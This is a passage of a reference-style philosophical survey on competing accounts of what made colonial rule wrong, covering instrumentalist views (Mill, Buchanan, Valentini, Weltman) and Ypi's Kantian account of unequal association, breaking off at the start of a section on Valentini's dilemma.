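# Competing philosophical accounts of what made colonial rule wrong

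## What colonial rule was, and how philosophers test for its wrong

Colonial rule is the subjugation of one people by another, together with political and economic control of the subject people's territory. European states practised it across the Americas, Africa, Asia and the Pacific between the sixteenth and the twentieth century. Japan also practised it in Korea and Taiwan, and the United States in the Philippines. Almost everyone now agrees that colonial rule was deeply unjust, but philosophers disagree about what made it so. Part of the injustice is that colonial governments killed, enslaved and robbed on an enormous scale. But other governments have done the same to their own people, and we can imagine a colonial government that did none of it. Some philosophers think such a government would not have wronged its subjects. Others think it would have, and they trace the wrong to unequal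 terms of association, institutions that the governed could not see as their own, a people's loss of power over its future, unchecked power, disrespect, or the taking of land.

In *What's Wrong with Colonialism* (2013), the political theorist Lea Ypi defines colonial rule by two features, the subjugation of one people by another and control of territory. The first makes colonial rule a relation between political collectives rather than individuals or families. Ypi counts indigenous societies and tribal groups among these collectives, so a people without a state can be colonized. The second distinguishes colonial rule from relations such as apartheid, in which one group subordinates another within a single society.

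Colonial rule took several forms. In settler colonialism, groups from the ruling people move to the new land and try to reproduce their own language, culture and political values there, as British settlers did in Australia. In commercial colonialism, the rulers want goods and trade, and few of them settle. The best-known case is the British East India Company. Margaret Moore's *Justice and Colonialism* (2016) recounts how it began as a joint-stock company with a monopoly on trade in the Indies and gradually came to govern most of the Indian subcontinent. Parliament's Regulating Act of 1773 made clear that the company exercised this sovereignty on behalf of the Crown, and after the rebellions of 1857 the British state ruled India directly until 1947. "Civilising" colonialism, such as French rule in West Africa, is named for the rulers' declared purpose of educating peoples they regarded as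 barbarian.

These forms overlap. French Algeria was a settler colony, and France also described its policy there as a civilising mission. Moore classifies colonial rule differently, adding land empires such as Rome's and separating company rule from direct rule overseas. She doubts that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions would cover every case. Daniel Butt (2013) similarly worries in *Colonialism and Postcolonialism* that a narrow definition excludes communities that regard their own treatment as colonial, while a broad one counts almost any unequal relation between countries as colonialism.

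Butt identifies three features that recur in descriptions of colonial rule. The first is domination, in which one people subjugates another, denies it self-determination and rules it from a separate political jurisdiction. The second is cultural imposition, in which colonisers try to press their customs on the colonised out of a belief in racial superiority, out of missionary zeal or to secure control. The third is exploitation, and Butt's examples are the slave trade, the seizure of natural resources and cultural property, unfair terms of trade and the forcible introduction of capitalist production.

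### Ruling for the subjects' own good

Colonial powers seldom described themselves as exploiters. After the First World War, the victors placed the former German colonies and parts of the Ottoman Empire under "mandates", in which a state governed a territory on behalf of the new League of Nations. Under *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*, the well-being and development of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" was to be "a sacred trust of civilization", and "advanced nations" were to exercise tutelage over them. The article graded these peoples. For certain formerly Ottoman communities, it foresaw independence and required attention to the inhabitants' wishes in the choice of ruling power. For Central Africa, it required freedom of conscience and a ban on the slave trade but did not mention the inhabitants' wishes. Every ruling power had to report each year, and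 a permanent commission examined the reports.

Anna Stilz (2015), in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, warns against dismissing all this as rhetoric. Former colonial administrators often sat on the commission, but it did investigate and publicise abuses.

The United States had made a similar argument in the Philippines, which it took from Spain after the war of 1898. Many Filipinos had supported the Americans and expected independence. Instead, the *Proclamation to the people of the Philippine Islands* of 4 April 1899 announced that the American government's aim was the well-being, prosperity and happiness of the Philippine people and their advancement among the civilised peoples of the world. The commission that Washington sent under Jacob Schurman, the president of Cornell University, reported the following year. According to the Country Studies history of the Philippines, the commissioners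 acknowledged that Filipinos wanted independence but declared the country not ready for it. They recommended a two-chamber legislature, self-governing provinces and towns, and free elementary schools.

The UN General Assembly (1960) rejected this kind of argument in its Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples, which stated that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". Forty-three African and Asian countries sponsored the text, which passed by 89 votes to none with 9 abstentions, according to the UN's account, *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*.

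While the Assembly did not claim that every dependent territory had enough schools or trained officials, it denied that a shortage of them could justify delaying independence. A defender of the mandates would want an argument for that conclusion, since people plainly do suffer under governments that cannot function. A reply must explain why a people may govern itself before outsiders think it ready, even when the outsiders are right about the shortage.

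### Taking the atrocities away

Philosophers have tried to find what made colonial rule wrong by imagining a colonial regime without the massacres, forced labour and plunder, but with foreign rule still in place, and asking whether its subjects would still have a complaint. If they would, the complaint is grounded in foreign rule itself. Ypi grants that an account of the brutality would capture most of the wrong of colonial rule as it actually happened. But such an account would leave milder forms of colonial rule unchallenged, and she wants to know what is wrong even with those.

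Stilz gives the exercise a historical setting by asking readers to suppose that colonial reformers had succeeded. From the late nineteenth century, groups such as the British Anti-Slavery and Aborigines Protection Society campaigned against lynching, forced labour and exploitation in the colonies without questioning colonial rule itself. A French critic of forced labour wrote in 1934 that he wanted to purify colonisation because he thought it was just in general.

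Stilz argues that conquest alone does not explain the remaining complaint against colonial rule, because nearly every existing state rests partly on conquest. France took Normandy and Languedoc in the thirteenth century, and few people think that it must now give them back. The passage of time does not explain why colonial rule seems different, since Britain conquered Ireland and India long before the United States conquered its Southwest. She concludes that the problem must lie in the continuing relation between ruler and ruled, however that relation began. Moore adds that some colonial regimes replaced local princes or the officials of an earlier empire, so the conquerors there destroyed no self-governing community.

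Laura Valentini criticizes subtraction in *On the Distinctive Procedural Wrong of Colonialism* (2015). She points out that people form their moral intuitions on real takeovers, which tend to be violent and predatory, so those intuitions may be unreliable when a philosopher describes a takeover without violence. Butt has a broader concern about the literature on colonialism. He warns that Western academics who write with little regard for those who lived under colonial rule risk misunderstanding the injustice and even compounding it. He also distinguishes judging colonialists as people from judging colonialism as a practice. The thought experiments concern only the practice. The system a district officer served may have wronged everyone in the district even if he was kind and conscientious.

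### Four questions in one

"What was wrong with colonial rule?" can mean at least four things. Philosophers use subtraction to look for a *per se* wrong, one that belongs to colonial rule as such and would remain even without any atrocities. A *distinctive* wrong is one that sets colonial rule apart from other injustices. A wrong can be per se without being distinctive. If every possible colony denies its subjects an equal say in government, that denial would be a per se wrong of colonial rule, but not a distinctive one, because every home-grown dictatorship denies its subjects the same thing.

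The *fundamental* wrong is the one from which the other serious wrongs derive, or which breaches a more basic principle than they do. Daniel Weltman (2026), in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism*, takes this definition from Ritwik Agrawal and Allen Buchanan, who identify the fundamental wrong as the assumption that colonised people were not competent adults. A fundamental wrong need not be a per se wrong. For example, contempt for the colonised might lie behind most of what colonial officials did, but we could still imagine a colony whose rulers felt none.

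Historians are better placed than philosophers to answer the separate question of what did the most *harm*. In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium held as private property from 1884 to 1908, officials took families hostage until the men had gathered their quota of wild rubber. Stilz cites an estimate that up to half of the inhabitants died. A theory of what would be wrong with a harmless colony does not address those deaths, but a philosopher who holds it can still think them just as terrible.

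Confusing these questions causes trouble. Weltman objects that Agrawal and Buchanan fault Ypi, Stilz and others for poor accounts of the fundamental wrong, when those writers were looking for the per se wrong. He also thinks that Ypi mistakes a per se wrong for a unique one. Ypi describes "a distinctive wrong within a larger family of wrongs" that includes apartheid societies, oppressed minorities and seriously unequal alliances, so it is open to dispute how distinctive she takes the wrong to be. *So, what's wrong with colonialism* presents epistemic injustice, here the denial of the existence and traditions of the colonised, as the "foundational and distinctive" feature of colonialism. Evidence that this feature is foundational would not establish that it is distinctive, or vice versa.

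### Five test cases

Thought experiments differ in what they remove, and five of them separate the main accounts.

In the *benign colony*, outsiders govern well and respect their subjects' basic rights, but the subjects have no vote. A League mandate that kept every promise in Article 22 would be an example. Ypi and Stilz both consider such a regime when they ask what is wrong with colonial rule at its best.

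In the *enfranchised annexation*, the annexed people also have the vote. Stilz imagines that in 2011 France went beyond supporting the Libyan uprising, overthrew Muammar Qaddafi's dictatorship itself and annexed the country as it had annexed Algeria in 1830. France then governs Libya justly and makes the Libyans equal citizens of a larger French republic, all without their agreement. The case has partial precedents. Ireland elected members to the House of Commons in London from 1801 until 1922, and France extended the vote to all adult Algerians in the 1950s.

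In Valentini's thought experiment, the *justice-neutral takeover*, Sweden takes over Canada peacefully but without asking, and governs it reasonably justly. Canadians keep their civil liberties, their social services and an equal part in political decisions. Valentini stipulates that the new state is as just as the old one.

Valentini also describes a *welcomed takeover*, in which one state takes over another that is ruled by tyrants. The tyrants, who claim to speak for their people, strongly oppose the takeover, but most of their subjects are glad of it because they expect to live better.

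The *contented colony* is a hypothetical case invented for comparison, not one from the literature. Foreigners run the country well, and their subjects endorse the arrangement but cannot change or end it. The closest published example is in Valentini's article, where a slave has agreed to serve a wholly benevolent master. The agreement leaves the slave no worse off, but the master still has the final say on everything.

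### What a people can lose

No individual Canadian loses a civil or political right in the Swedish case. If the Canadians lose anything, they lose it together, and what they lose is usually called collective self-determination, which means that a political community decides for itself how to govern itself and what to do. This is different from democracy. Moore mentions an indigenous community whose members can all vote but who do not govern themselves as a community, because a larger white majority outvotes them. On the other hand, a people under a local dictator has no democracy, although no foreigner rules it.

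It is less clear who suffers the loss. "Canada" may be shorthand for all Canadians, or it may name a group agent, a collective that can form and act on its own decisions, as a state does when it signs a treaty or declares war. Valentini, who uses this distinction to argue against Ypi, counts North Korea as a group agent whatever one thinks of its policies, because she does not treat group agency as a mark of merit.

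Normative individualists hold that groups, even those that are agents, matter morally only through the legitimate interests of individual people. Someone may have an interest in stealing from his neighbours or in stopping them from supporting a rival party, but that interest is illegitimate and justice does not protect it. Valentini says the same of a corrupt official's interest in the survival of his tyranny. A normative individualist who objects to the Swedish takeover therefore has to name some legitimate interest of individual Canadians that the Swedes have damaged. Moore sees a dilemma for liberals in this. They are sure that colonial rule was wrong, but they hesitate to say that communities should govern themselves *as communities*, for fear of giving the community a moral standing they would rather reserve for persons.

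A pro tanto wrong counts against an act, but other reasons can outweigh it. Stilz similarly treats claims to self-determination as varying in weight. A group has a very weighty claim when its rulers violate its members' human rights, deny them representation and leave them persistently alienated from their institutions. The claim is weaker when the members have justice and the vote but are still alienated, though she thinks it can still justify imposing at least moderate burdens on other people. So a philosopher can hold that every colony wrongs its subjects per se, and also accept that in some emergency other reasons would outweigh that wrong. Ypi sets aside the questions of what to make of oppressed groups whom benign colonial rule could have freed and whether humanitarian intervention is legitimate.

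### Moore's count

In 2016 Moore sorted theorists by how many injustices they find in colonial rule itself. Valentini and many earlier liberals find none. They hold that colonial rulers behaved unjustly, but that colonial rule need not have been unjust. Ypi and Stilz find one, political domination, though they explain it differently. Moore finds two, political domination and the taking of land. Butt and Kok-Chor Tan find three, which Butt lists as domination, cultural imposition and exploitation.

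The count is useful, although some of the entries fit loosely. Butt says that his three features regularly appear in descriptions of colonialism, not that every colony must have them. Moore says that her second injustice occurs only in settler colonies, and she thinks philosophers overlooked it because they used one word for so many kinds of rule. The thesis in Valentini's title also concerns a distinctive wrong, while Moore's heading concerns an inherent one.

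The literature has grown since then, mostly with work that finds colonial rule wrong per se. When Weltman listed examples of such work in 2026, he added Massimo Renzo, Han van Wietmarschen, Cara Nine and several others to Ypi and Stilz. He cited Valentini and himself for the view that colonial rule could in principle be free of wrong.

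## The view that colonial rule was wrong only for the injustices it caused

The simplest account holds that colonial rule was wrong only because of what colonial governments did to people. Stilz, who rejects this account, calls it instrumentalist. Instrumentalists hold that colonised peoples had a claim to independence because their rulers governed them unjustly, so a colonial government that ruled justly would have faced no such claim. This explains why Leopold's Congo was so much worse than most colonies. It also does not require us to believe in rights that belong to nations rather than to people. But instrumentalists have to judge each colony on its record, as many defenders of empire asked.

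### Mill on despotism

John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others, never for his own good. He made an exception for children and for peoples he considered to be in their "nonage", or legal childhood. Despotism was "a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", he wrote, provided that the despot aimed to improve them and actually did so. Such a ruler could use "any expedients" to achieve this. The exception lapsed once a people could improve itself through free and equal discussion.

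Two years later, in *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill applied the idea to the British Empire. He thought Canada and Australia were fit for representative government, and that Britain ought to let them go if they deliberately wanted to leave after a full trial of the union. He thought India was not yet fit for it, and that foreign rule there was "as legitimate as any other" if it did most to move the people to a higher stage of civilisation. He argued that a civilised nation ought to be able to supply good despots constantly, whereas a good native despot was a rare accident. He called colonial rulers who did not even aim at this "selfish usurpers". In *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, Mill denied that barbarians had any rights as a nation, except a right to treatment that would fit them to become one.

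Modern instrumentalists agree with Mill that a foreign government can earn legitimacy by its results, but they reject most of the rest of his view. They hold every government to one standard, whereas Mill ranked peoples and gave the lower ranks fewer rights. They also read the historical record differently. Weltman (2024), in *Saving cosmopolitanism from colonialism*, remarks that Mill and his fellow utilitarian Henry Sidgwick failed to notice how much utility colonial violence and exploitation destroyed.

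Yet *Considerations on Representative Government* also contains some of the best evidence against foreign rule. Mill writes that one people cannot really govern another, though it can keep the other as "a human cattle farm". Voters in England knew almost nothing about India. When they interfered, it was usually on behalf of the English settlers, who had friends at home and treated Indians as "mere dirt under their feet". Officials depended on local informants and tended to trust the servile ones. Mill thought that making rulers answer to the governed was the greatest security for good government, and that making them answer to anybody else was as likely to do harm as good.

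From this Mill concluded that India needed a permanent professional body, like the East India Company, in place of cabinet ministers. An instrumentalist can make a stronger case against colonial rule by arguing that if colonial rulers answer to people who live elsewhere and know little about the colony, we should expect abuse, and the long record of it was not bad luck. This would give us a strong reason to oppose any proposed colony. But it would not make colonial rule wrong in itself, since a particular colony might still be ruled without abuse.

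### Buchanan's test of legitimacy

Stilz's main modern example of an instrumentalist is Allen Buchanan. In *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004), Buchanan argued that international law should aim at justice and not only at peace among states. Under his test of legitimacy, which Stilz quotes, a state may rule a population if it does "a credible job of protecting at least the most basic human rights" of everyone under its power, and does so by means that respect human rights. The basic rights include life, physical security, subsistence, due process, free expression and association, and freedom from slavery and from religious or racial persecution.

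The second part of the test rules out Mill's "any expedients". A government could not use forced labour to build hospitals, even if the hospitals saved more people than the labour killed.

The list does not include the right to vote. Buchanan accepts that an undemocratic state can be legitimate where democracy is not feasible or would endanger other rights. If a country already has institutions for democratic authorisation, its government must use them to be fully legitimate. A benign colonial government could therefore be legitimate in a country that had never held elections. This is uncomfortable because that government would itself decide whether anyone built the institutions that would oblige it to hold elections.

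Buchanan applies the same test to independence. Michel Seymour (2007), in *Secession as a Remedial Right*, explains that for Buchanan nations are one kind of cultural group among many and deserve no rights that the others lack. On this view, no group has a *primary* right to self-determination, meaning a general right like the right of persons to be free and equal. A badly treated people has only a remedial right to claim independence from a government that persists in genocide or other massive violations of basic rights, and perhaps also from one that keeps breaking an agreement on regional autonomy. By this test, the Congolese had an overwhelming claim to independence from Leopold, but the subjects of a League of Nations mandate that protected their basic rights by decent means might have had none.

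Buchanan also bars usurpation. A government is not legitimate if it came into being by destroying or displacing a legitimate state through a serious injustice. Stilz thinks that this bar, which could count against even a well-run colony, does not cover most precolonial societies. Many of them had sophisticated systems of government, but they were not Western-style states that met Buchanan's criteria for protecting rights. By those criteria, a coloniser who destroyed one did not displace a legitimate state. Buchanan also suggests 1945 as a kind of statute of limitations, and Stilz points out that the colonial powers had acquired all their territories by then.

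Stilz also objects that the bar does not follow from Buchanan's concern with human rights, and that it is unclear what other value supports it. Buchanan could perhaps defend it as a deterrent, because conquerors who can never become legitimate have less reason to conquer. A deterrent would presumably do more good if it protected every society, legitimate or not, so this defence might also answer Stilz's point about scope. But the rule would then be justified by the harm that conquest usually does, and the subjects of a colony where that harm was absent could complain only that their rulers had broken a useful rule.

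Stilz's basic objection to instrumentalists is that they can see no difference between a domestic government that protects basic rights and a foreign one that does the same, because they treat people as beneficiaries of institutions and ignore their interest in making those institutions. She concedes that a committed instrumentalist may answer that benevolent colonialism is not wrong. Buchanan may not be so committed, given the account of colonialism's fundamental wrong that he and Agrawal later developed. Valentini and Weltman come closer to giving that answer.

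### Why a just takeover might wrong nobody

As a normative individualist, Valentini asks whose legitimate interests a takeover damages, and she counts an interest as legitimate only if it is consistent with justice. In the welcomed takeover, the tyrants had no legitimate interest in keeping power, and their subjects' legitimate interests are better protected than before. The invaders overrode the will of the state, but a state has no moral standing apart from the legitimate interests it serves, and this one was violating them. So nobody has a complaint against the takeover as such. If the invaders killed civilians on the way in, the complaint would be about the killing. Valentini concludes that a takeover that increases justice cannot be wrongful.

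Valentini's example makes her conclusion look easier to accept than it is, because most of the subjects *want* the invaders to come. If they hated the tyrant but also wanted no foreigner to replace him, their wish to choose the next government themselves would be compatible with justice, so nothing in her premises would make it illegitimate. She would probably reply, as she does to Ypi, that no government has the agreement of all its subjects, and that a policeman may stop an attacker who never consented to the police. This argument shows that individuals have no veto over just coercion, but it less clearly shows that a whole population's wish not to be annexed has no weight.

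Valentini thinks that individualists can disagree about the justice-neutral takeover of Canada by Sweden, and she sketches two positions.

Some individualists hold that a political community matters *only* because it secures just relations among its members. Sweden secures them equally well, so Canada's lack of consent makes no moral difference. What matters is whether individuals have equal status under the law, regardless of who makes the law. On this position colonial rule did involve a procedural wrong, but so does any domestic government that treats its citizens as unequals. The wrong is not distinctive of colonial rule. (Here Valentini is stricter than Buchanan. If equal status includes an equal say, she must condemn the benign colony, whose subjects have no vote, along with every home-grown autocracy.)

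Many people will still feel that Sweden has wronged the Canadians. Valentini explains this feeling as a mistake, drawing on her doubts about intuitions formed in response to violent takeovers. She argues that a blanket norm against all takeovers is the best policy in the real world, but that the intuition that goes with it is wrong when a takeover is peaceful and leaves everyone's rights intact.

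She admits that the takeover may still seem wrong to readers who take the peaceful description at face value. Those readers could hold that people have legitimate interests in their political community beyond being treated justly. These might include an interest in seeing institutions as one's own creation, which Stilz proposes, or an interest in not being disrespected. Either interest would mean that Sweden wrongs the Canadians. But people have a legitimate interest in having others honour their community's will only if that community is reasonably just, and Valentini thinks that many colonised communities probably were not. She adds that the same was true of their colonisers and that this made nobody morally superior. So either there is no distinctive procedural wrong, or there is one and colonisers almost never committed it.

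The second half of that conclusion is an empirical claim about hundreds of societies, and Valentini supports it with a footnote to two articles, both about West Africa. She also begins by saying that real colonisation "virtually never" involved the wrong, but her evidence is that "many" colonised communities "probably" fell short of reasonable justice. Others may have met that standard, and their members would have the complaint she describes.

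The argument also depends heavily on what counts as a reasonably just society, which she leaves to the reader. If a society must secure basic liberties and equal opportunity for everyone, hardly any state qualified in 1800, and a peaceful Dutch annexation of Denmark would not have been procedurally wrong either. With a lower standard, more of the colonised societies qualify, and historians would have to determine which ones case by case.

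### Weltman's cosmopolitan defence

Weltman reaches a similar conclusion from cosmopolitanism, the view that moral concern and duties do not stop at borders. This view can seem to justify colonialism. If everyone's rights matter equally everywhere, it seems that a state may invade another to protect those rights and stay as long as necessary, which sounds like a civilising mission. If borders should be open, or if humanity owns the earth in common, then settlers may apparently move in and outvote the inhabitants.

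Most cosmopolitans respond by adding a right to self-determination, or some principle of fair political association, that would block these results. Weltman recommends that they accept the results instead. On the view he calls cosmopolitan instrumentalism, when colonialism is wrong, it is wrong because of its effects, so a harmless colony would be permissible in principle.

Weltman insists that this is no defence of actual colonial powers. Their rule brought massacres, famines, enslavement and racial domination, and created inequalities between countries that persist today. He then checks the record against several cosmopolitan theories. Charles Beitz asks for a just global distribution of resources, but colonial powers took from the poor to give to the rich. Onora O'Neill wants institutions that secure everyone's external freedom, and Gillian Brock wants everyone to have the opportunity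 to meet their needs. Colonial regimes provided neither. Weltman says that no colonial project has ever met any cosmopolitan theorist's standard of justice. This strong generalisation is rather safe, because few governments of any kind have met those standards. The scale of the injustice matters more to his case, and he compares the colonisers' failure to achieve minimal justice with Hitler's and Pol Pot's.

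Weltman doubts that we should even want to condemn colonialism in itself. He imagines Afghans who flee a famine, claim part of Colorado to grow food, and set up a peaceful democracy there that respects everyone's rights. In another case, climate change makes a former British colony uninhabitable, Britain refuses to let the citizens in, and they peacefully seize the Isle of Wight. In a third, the United States becomes a genocidal dictatorship and an international coalition intervenes to stop the killing.

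These cases persuade partly because Weltman defines colonialism as one political group bringing a territorially distinct group under its control without that group's consent. If colonial rule also requires subjugation, it is doubtful that the Coloradans live under it, since they have equal rights in a democracy. The intervention case has a different problem. A coalition may be right to occupy a country to stop a genocide even if occupation is always pro tanto wrong, because the lives saved may outweigh that wrong. To show that nothing is wrong with colonialism per se, Weltman needs a case where nothing has to be outweighed. A better test is his case in which Canada annexes the United States without bloodshed and brings it universal health care.

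Weltman rejects a strong right to self-determination because accepting it would require cosmopolitans to give up too much. A group with such a right could presumably close its borders, refuse to share its wealth with poorer countries, and secede unilaterally. Many of Canada's First Nations oppose independence for Quebec because they expect to be worse off under it, and Weltman thinks justice should settle the matter rather than Quebec's right to decide. He does not claim to have refuted every theory of self-determination. Someone might defend a narrower right not to live under outside rule and still support open borders and global taxation, but they would need to explain why the right doesn't also let a group close its borders or keep its wealth.

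He also argues that instrumental criticism has a respectable history. His example is the Indian National Congress's 1930 declaration demanding complete self-rule, which he says mostly listed particular harms, such as economic ruin and restrictions on speech. This describes most of the text fairly, but the passage he quotes begins by charging that Britain had "not only deprived the Indian people of their freedom" before it turns to exploitation. The declaration lists the loss of freedom separately, and it asks for independence rather than better administration.

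### Is the contrary intuition a false positive?

Moore objects that instrumentalists cannot explain the deep intuition that colonial rule always wrongs its subjects. She compares it to the intuition about slavery and says that people often treat both as fixed points from which moral theory should start. Weltman, much like Valentini, answers that colonial atrocities rightly evoke strong feelings, and that if we could set those feelings aside, we should not be surprised to find that what remains is potentially innocuous.

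Moore's comparison with slavery raises a difficulty for this answer. Real slavery was also violent and predatory, and a blanket norm against it is certainly the best policy, so by the same reasoning our objection to the slave's position under a wholly benevolent master would be another false positive. Few people would accept that. Valentini herself uses the case to argue that a master who always does what his slave wants may still have an objectionable relation to him. This is not a contradiction, because she is arguing against Ypi, who shares the intuition. But she needs some reason to dismiss the intuition about Canada and keep the one about the slave.

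Valentini can distinguish the two cases, because the slave lacks equal status as an individual and the Canadians have it. The distinction is a good one, but it depends on the theory that only individual status matters, which critics of the takeover dispute. It has nothing to do with how people acquire their intuitions. Someone who already accepts the theory will find the debunking explanation of a leftover feeling plausible, but for anyone else it is a guess about psychology, for which Valentini offers no psychological evidence.

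She might restrict the debunking to unrealistic cases, so that it covers Sweden and Canada without affecting everyday moral judgement. But it would then also cover the Afghans in Colorado and the Canadian annexation of the United States, where Weltman expects us to feel that nothing is wrong. If our reactions to harmless takeovers are unreliable, our favourable reactions are unreliable too.

The explanation also fits one realistic case badly. Valentini allows that the British government might have committed a wrong, perhaps even a distinctively "colonial" one, if it had refused Scotland its referendum in 2014. She sets the point aside because she is disputing the idea that a government must track the will of every subject. But Scots already had civil rights and the vote, and nobody expected a refusal to lead to massacres or plunder. If a refusal would still have wronged them, neither fear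 of violence nor loss of equal legal status explains why.

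## The view that it forced peoples into association on unequal terms

Ypi argues that colonial rule is wrong because colonisers create and maintain a political association that denies its members equal and reciprocal terms of cooperation. Refusing Scotland a referendum would have been objectionable on similar grounds, since one party to the union would have decided for both. Good roads and honest courts do not answer Ypi's objection, because it concerns how two peoples stand towards each other. She offers the account to readers who reject nationalism, and she does not rely on any right of the colonised to their territory.

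### Visitors and conquerors

Ypi starts from Immanuel Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant held that people have a "cosmopolitan" right to visit foreign countries and to offer the inhabitants trade or political ties. The inhabitants may refuse the offer, but they may not treat visitors as enemies merely for making it.

The right to visit already had a bad history. In the 1530s the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria argued that Spaniards could bring the American peoples goods they lacked and take away their gold and silver. He wrote that natural law obliged the local princes to love the Spaniards, so the princes had no right to stop this trade without due cause. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius later defended free passage for merchants and their cargoes, and Ypi notes that such arguments helped to justify the chartered trading companies. If a prince did wrong by closing his harbour,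 anyone who forced it open could claim to be defending a right.

Kant retained the right to visit other countries but used it to criticise the trading companies. He condemned the inhabitants of the Barbary Coast for enslaving stranded travellers, but he was harsher about the commercial states of Europe, which he said treated visiting a country as equivalent to conquering it. In the East Indies, they brought in soldiers on the pretext of setting up trading posts, then oppressed the inhabitants and stirred up wars between Indian states. Kant thought China and Japan were wise to restrict European traders after some experience of them.

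Kant objected to colonial takeovers even when they involved no violence. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he argued that settlers may settle on land that herders or hunters depend on only by contract, and that the contract must not exploit the inhabitants' ignorance about giving up land. A settler who buys a valley from people who do not realise they are selling it has set the terms alone, even though he has used no force.

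*Colonialism in Kant's Political Philosophy* (Williams 2014) describes a dispute among scholars about how far Kant was a critic of empire. Robert Bernasconi reads Kant's remarks on colonialism as consistent with his earlier, narrow-minded writings on race, while Pauline Kleingeld and Allen Wood think those writings are not wholly typical of him. Ypi's argument does not depend on the answer, because she can use Kant's principle even if he applied it badly.

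### Making an association and running it

Ypi argues that an association can deny people equal terms in how it is created or in its internal rules. In her view, colonial rule always denies them in its creation, because one side decides that there will be an association, and on what terms, and imposes it on the other. Its rules often deny them too, by not giving every member an equal part.

The benign colony fails both in how the association was formed and in its terms. In the enfranchised annexation, Libyans vote as equal citizens of the French republic, so the internal rules may be fair, but France made the union without them. In the reverse case, nobody forced Valentini's slave to serve his master, but the slave has no equal part in the relationship.

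Ypi requires that everybody have a say and that neither group get more than the other for comparable claims, but she does not prescribe a constitution. How much the two peoples must share depends on what brings them into contact, so peoples who only trade may need little more than common rules of trade. She also leaves open how they should vote and represent minorities.

This allows Ypi to criticise relations between formally independent countries. Her example is *Françafrique*, a word that Félix Houphouët-Boigny, president of Côte d'Ivoire, coined to praise the ties between France and its former colonies. Critics now use it for the dependence those ties involve. A former colony may have its own territory and government and still depend on France in almost every economic and political matter. Ypi thinks that returning the territory has not remedied the wrong in such cases.

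Signed agreements are not enough either, because the parties must have negotiated in good faith. The Treaty of Waitangi (1840), under which Britain annexed New Zealand, exists in two versions. In the English text, the Māori chiefs cede "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty". In the Māori text, they give up "the government over their land" but keep the "unqualified exercise of their chieftainship". The chieftainship they kept is close to what the British thought they had acquired. Elsewhere, Europeans bargained with people whom they had made dependent on alcohol, or with neighbouring tribes in an arms race over European guns.

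A defender of the settlers might blame such failures on misunderstanding. The English saw land as a commodity that could be sold permanently, whereas many indigenous peoples saw a deed as a provisional agreement about use. Ypi accepts that these differences were real but thinks people overstate them. When William Penn negotiated with the Lenape and the Susquehannock, he relied on mediators who had learned their customs and attended their ceremonies. Other settlers could presumably have done the same.

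### A duty that nobody may enforce

Despite this history, Ypi argues that peoples have a duty to associate rather than leave each other alone. People will go on travelling, trading and fleeing, and their claims to land and resources will conflict. Neither residents nor newcomers can fairly judge their own case, so they need common institutions. When two peoples meet, they must refrain from hostility, talk to each other as equals, and set up an association whose rules reflect that equality.

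Yet neither side may force the other to do this. Suppose that Susan has a duty to form an association with Lina, and that they have to talk to work out its terms. Lina refuses. Ypi thinks that Lina may be acting wrongly, but that Susan would also act wrongly if she assaulted Lina to make her talk. Lina keeps her other rights, such as the right to defend herself, even if she has no claim to the disputed land. And she would not have helped to write any terms that she accepted under assault. An offer backed by force is closer to a threat, so people who resist it commit no injustice, even if they were morally wrong to refuse the offer.

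Here Ypi disagrees with Kant, who thought that individuals may force one another into a state but that organised political communities may not. She suspects he drew this distinction because he thought individuals outside a state have no substantive rights, not even to self-defence, whereas an organised community already guarantees some. Kantians might therefore reject the example of Susan and Lina. But Ypi could drop the example, because colonial rule is a relation between organised peoples, and she agrees with Kant about those.

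If nobody may enforce the duty, residents could refuse every offer and give hungry outsiders nothing. Ypi recommends moral pressure, and she makes an exception for outsiders who are unarmed and desperate. They may use land that the residents can spare without endangering their own lives or other basic rights. This use is provisional, does not exclude anyone else, and cannot be the basis for legitimate institutions. By this standard, Weltman's starving Afghans could plant crops in Colorado but could not set up a government over the Coloradans, even a democratic one, and it is the government that makes the case colonial on Weltman's definition.

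The philosopher Cara Nine worries that the duty to associate would still let settlers in. Weltman illustrates her objection with an example in *Colonialism, Injustices of the Past, and the Hole in Nine*. Val and Adrien have agreed to turn a plot of land into a cinema. A newcomer arrives whom they must treat as an equal, so the newcomer can reopen the decision and perhaps block the cinema. Enough newcomers could do the same across a whole country through reciprocal procedures, because Ypi treats established uses of land as preferences to be considered alongside everyone else's. Nine would give existing associations, and the obligations within them, moral weight of their own.

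Weltman thinks that Nine has found a real gap but should leave it open, because a starving person ought to be able to grow potatoes where others are growing peonies. This argument covers emergencies, but it does not help a people that only wants to keep its valley as it is and faces many newcomers who are polite and well off. According to Ypi, nobody may force this people to associate, but it might be doing wrong if it refuses a fair offer, and if it accepts, it might be outvoted on what happens to the valley.

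### Why ordinary states are not colonies

If an association is wrong unless the people subjected to it consent, nearly every state seems to be wrong, because hardly anyone has consented to the state they live in. Ypi replies that colonisers impose their will on other people, while the citizens of an ordinary state are usually equally bound by the laws and equally able to change them. She compares colonial rule to a forced marriage and citizenship to being a child in a family. Children do not choose their families either, but this is less troubling because they eventually look after the older generation and take over running the household.

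Defenders of colonial rule, from Mill to the League of Nations, compared colonized peoples to children under guardianship. This comparison distinguishes colonies from ordinary states only if colonial guardianship ended differently from childhood. Children come of age at a fixed point, whether or not their parents think they are ready, whereas colonial rulers judged when their subjects were ready and had an interest in finding that they were not.

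Ypi admits that the comparison is simplified. Many states also began when a powerful group imposed its rule on others. Where this still disadvantages the descendants of the people who were subjected, she condemns those states for the same reason she condemns colonies. She adds that the injustice can end if the laws come to track the wronged group's will.

Ypi again uses marriage to discuss the takeover of a badly governed people. In her example, your parents have forced you to marry a man who drinks, hardly listens to you and rules the household harshly. They regret it, end the marriage and force you to marry somebody richer, more handsome and better regarded. The new husband is an improvement, but you still had no say in whom you married. Ypi concludes that annexation wrongs an oppressed people even if it brings them equal representation. She allows that the improvement might offset the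 wrong, so the wrong is pro tanto.

### Valentini's dilemma

Valentini asks whether consent must come from the individual members of the colonised people or from the people as a group agent. She argues that Ypi switches between the two.

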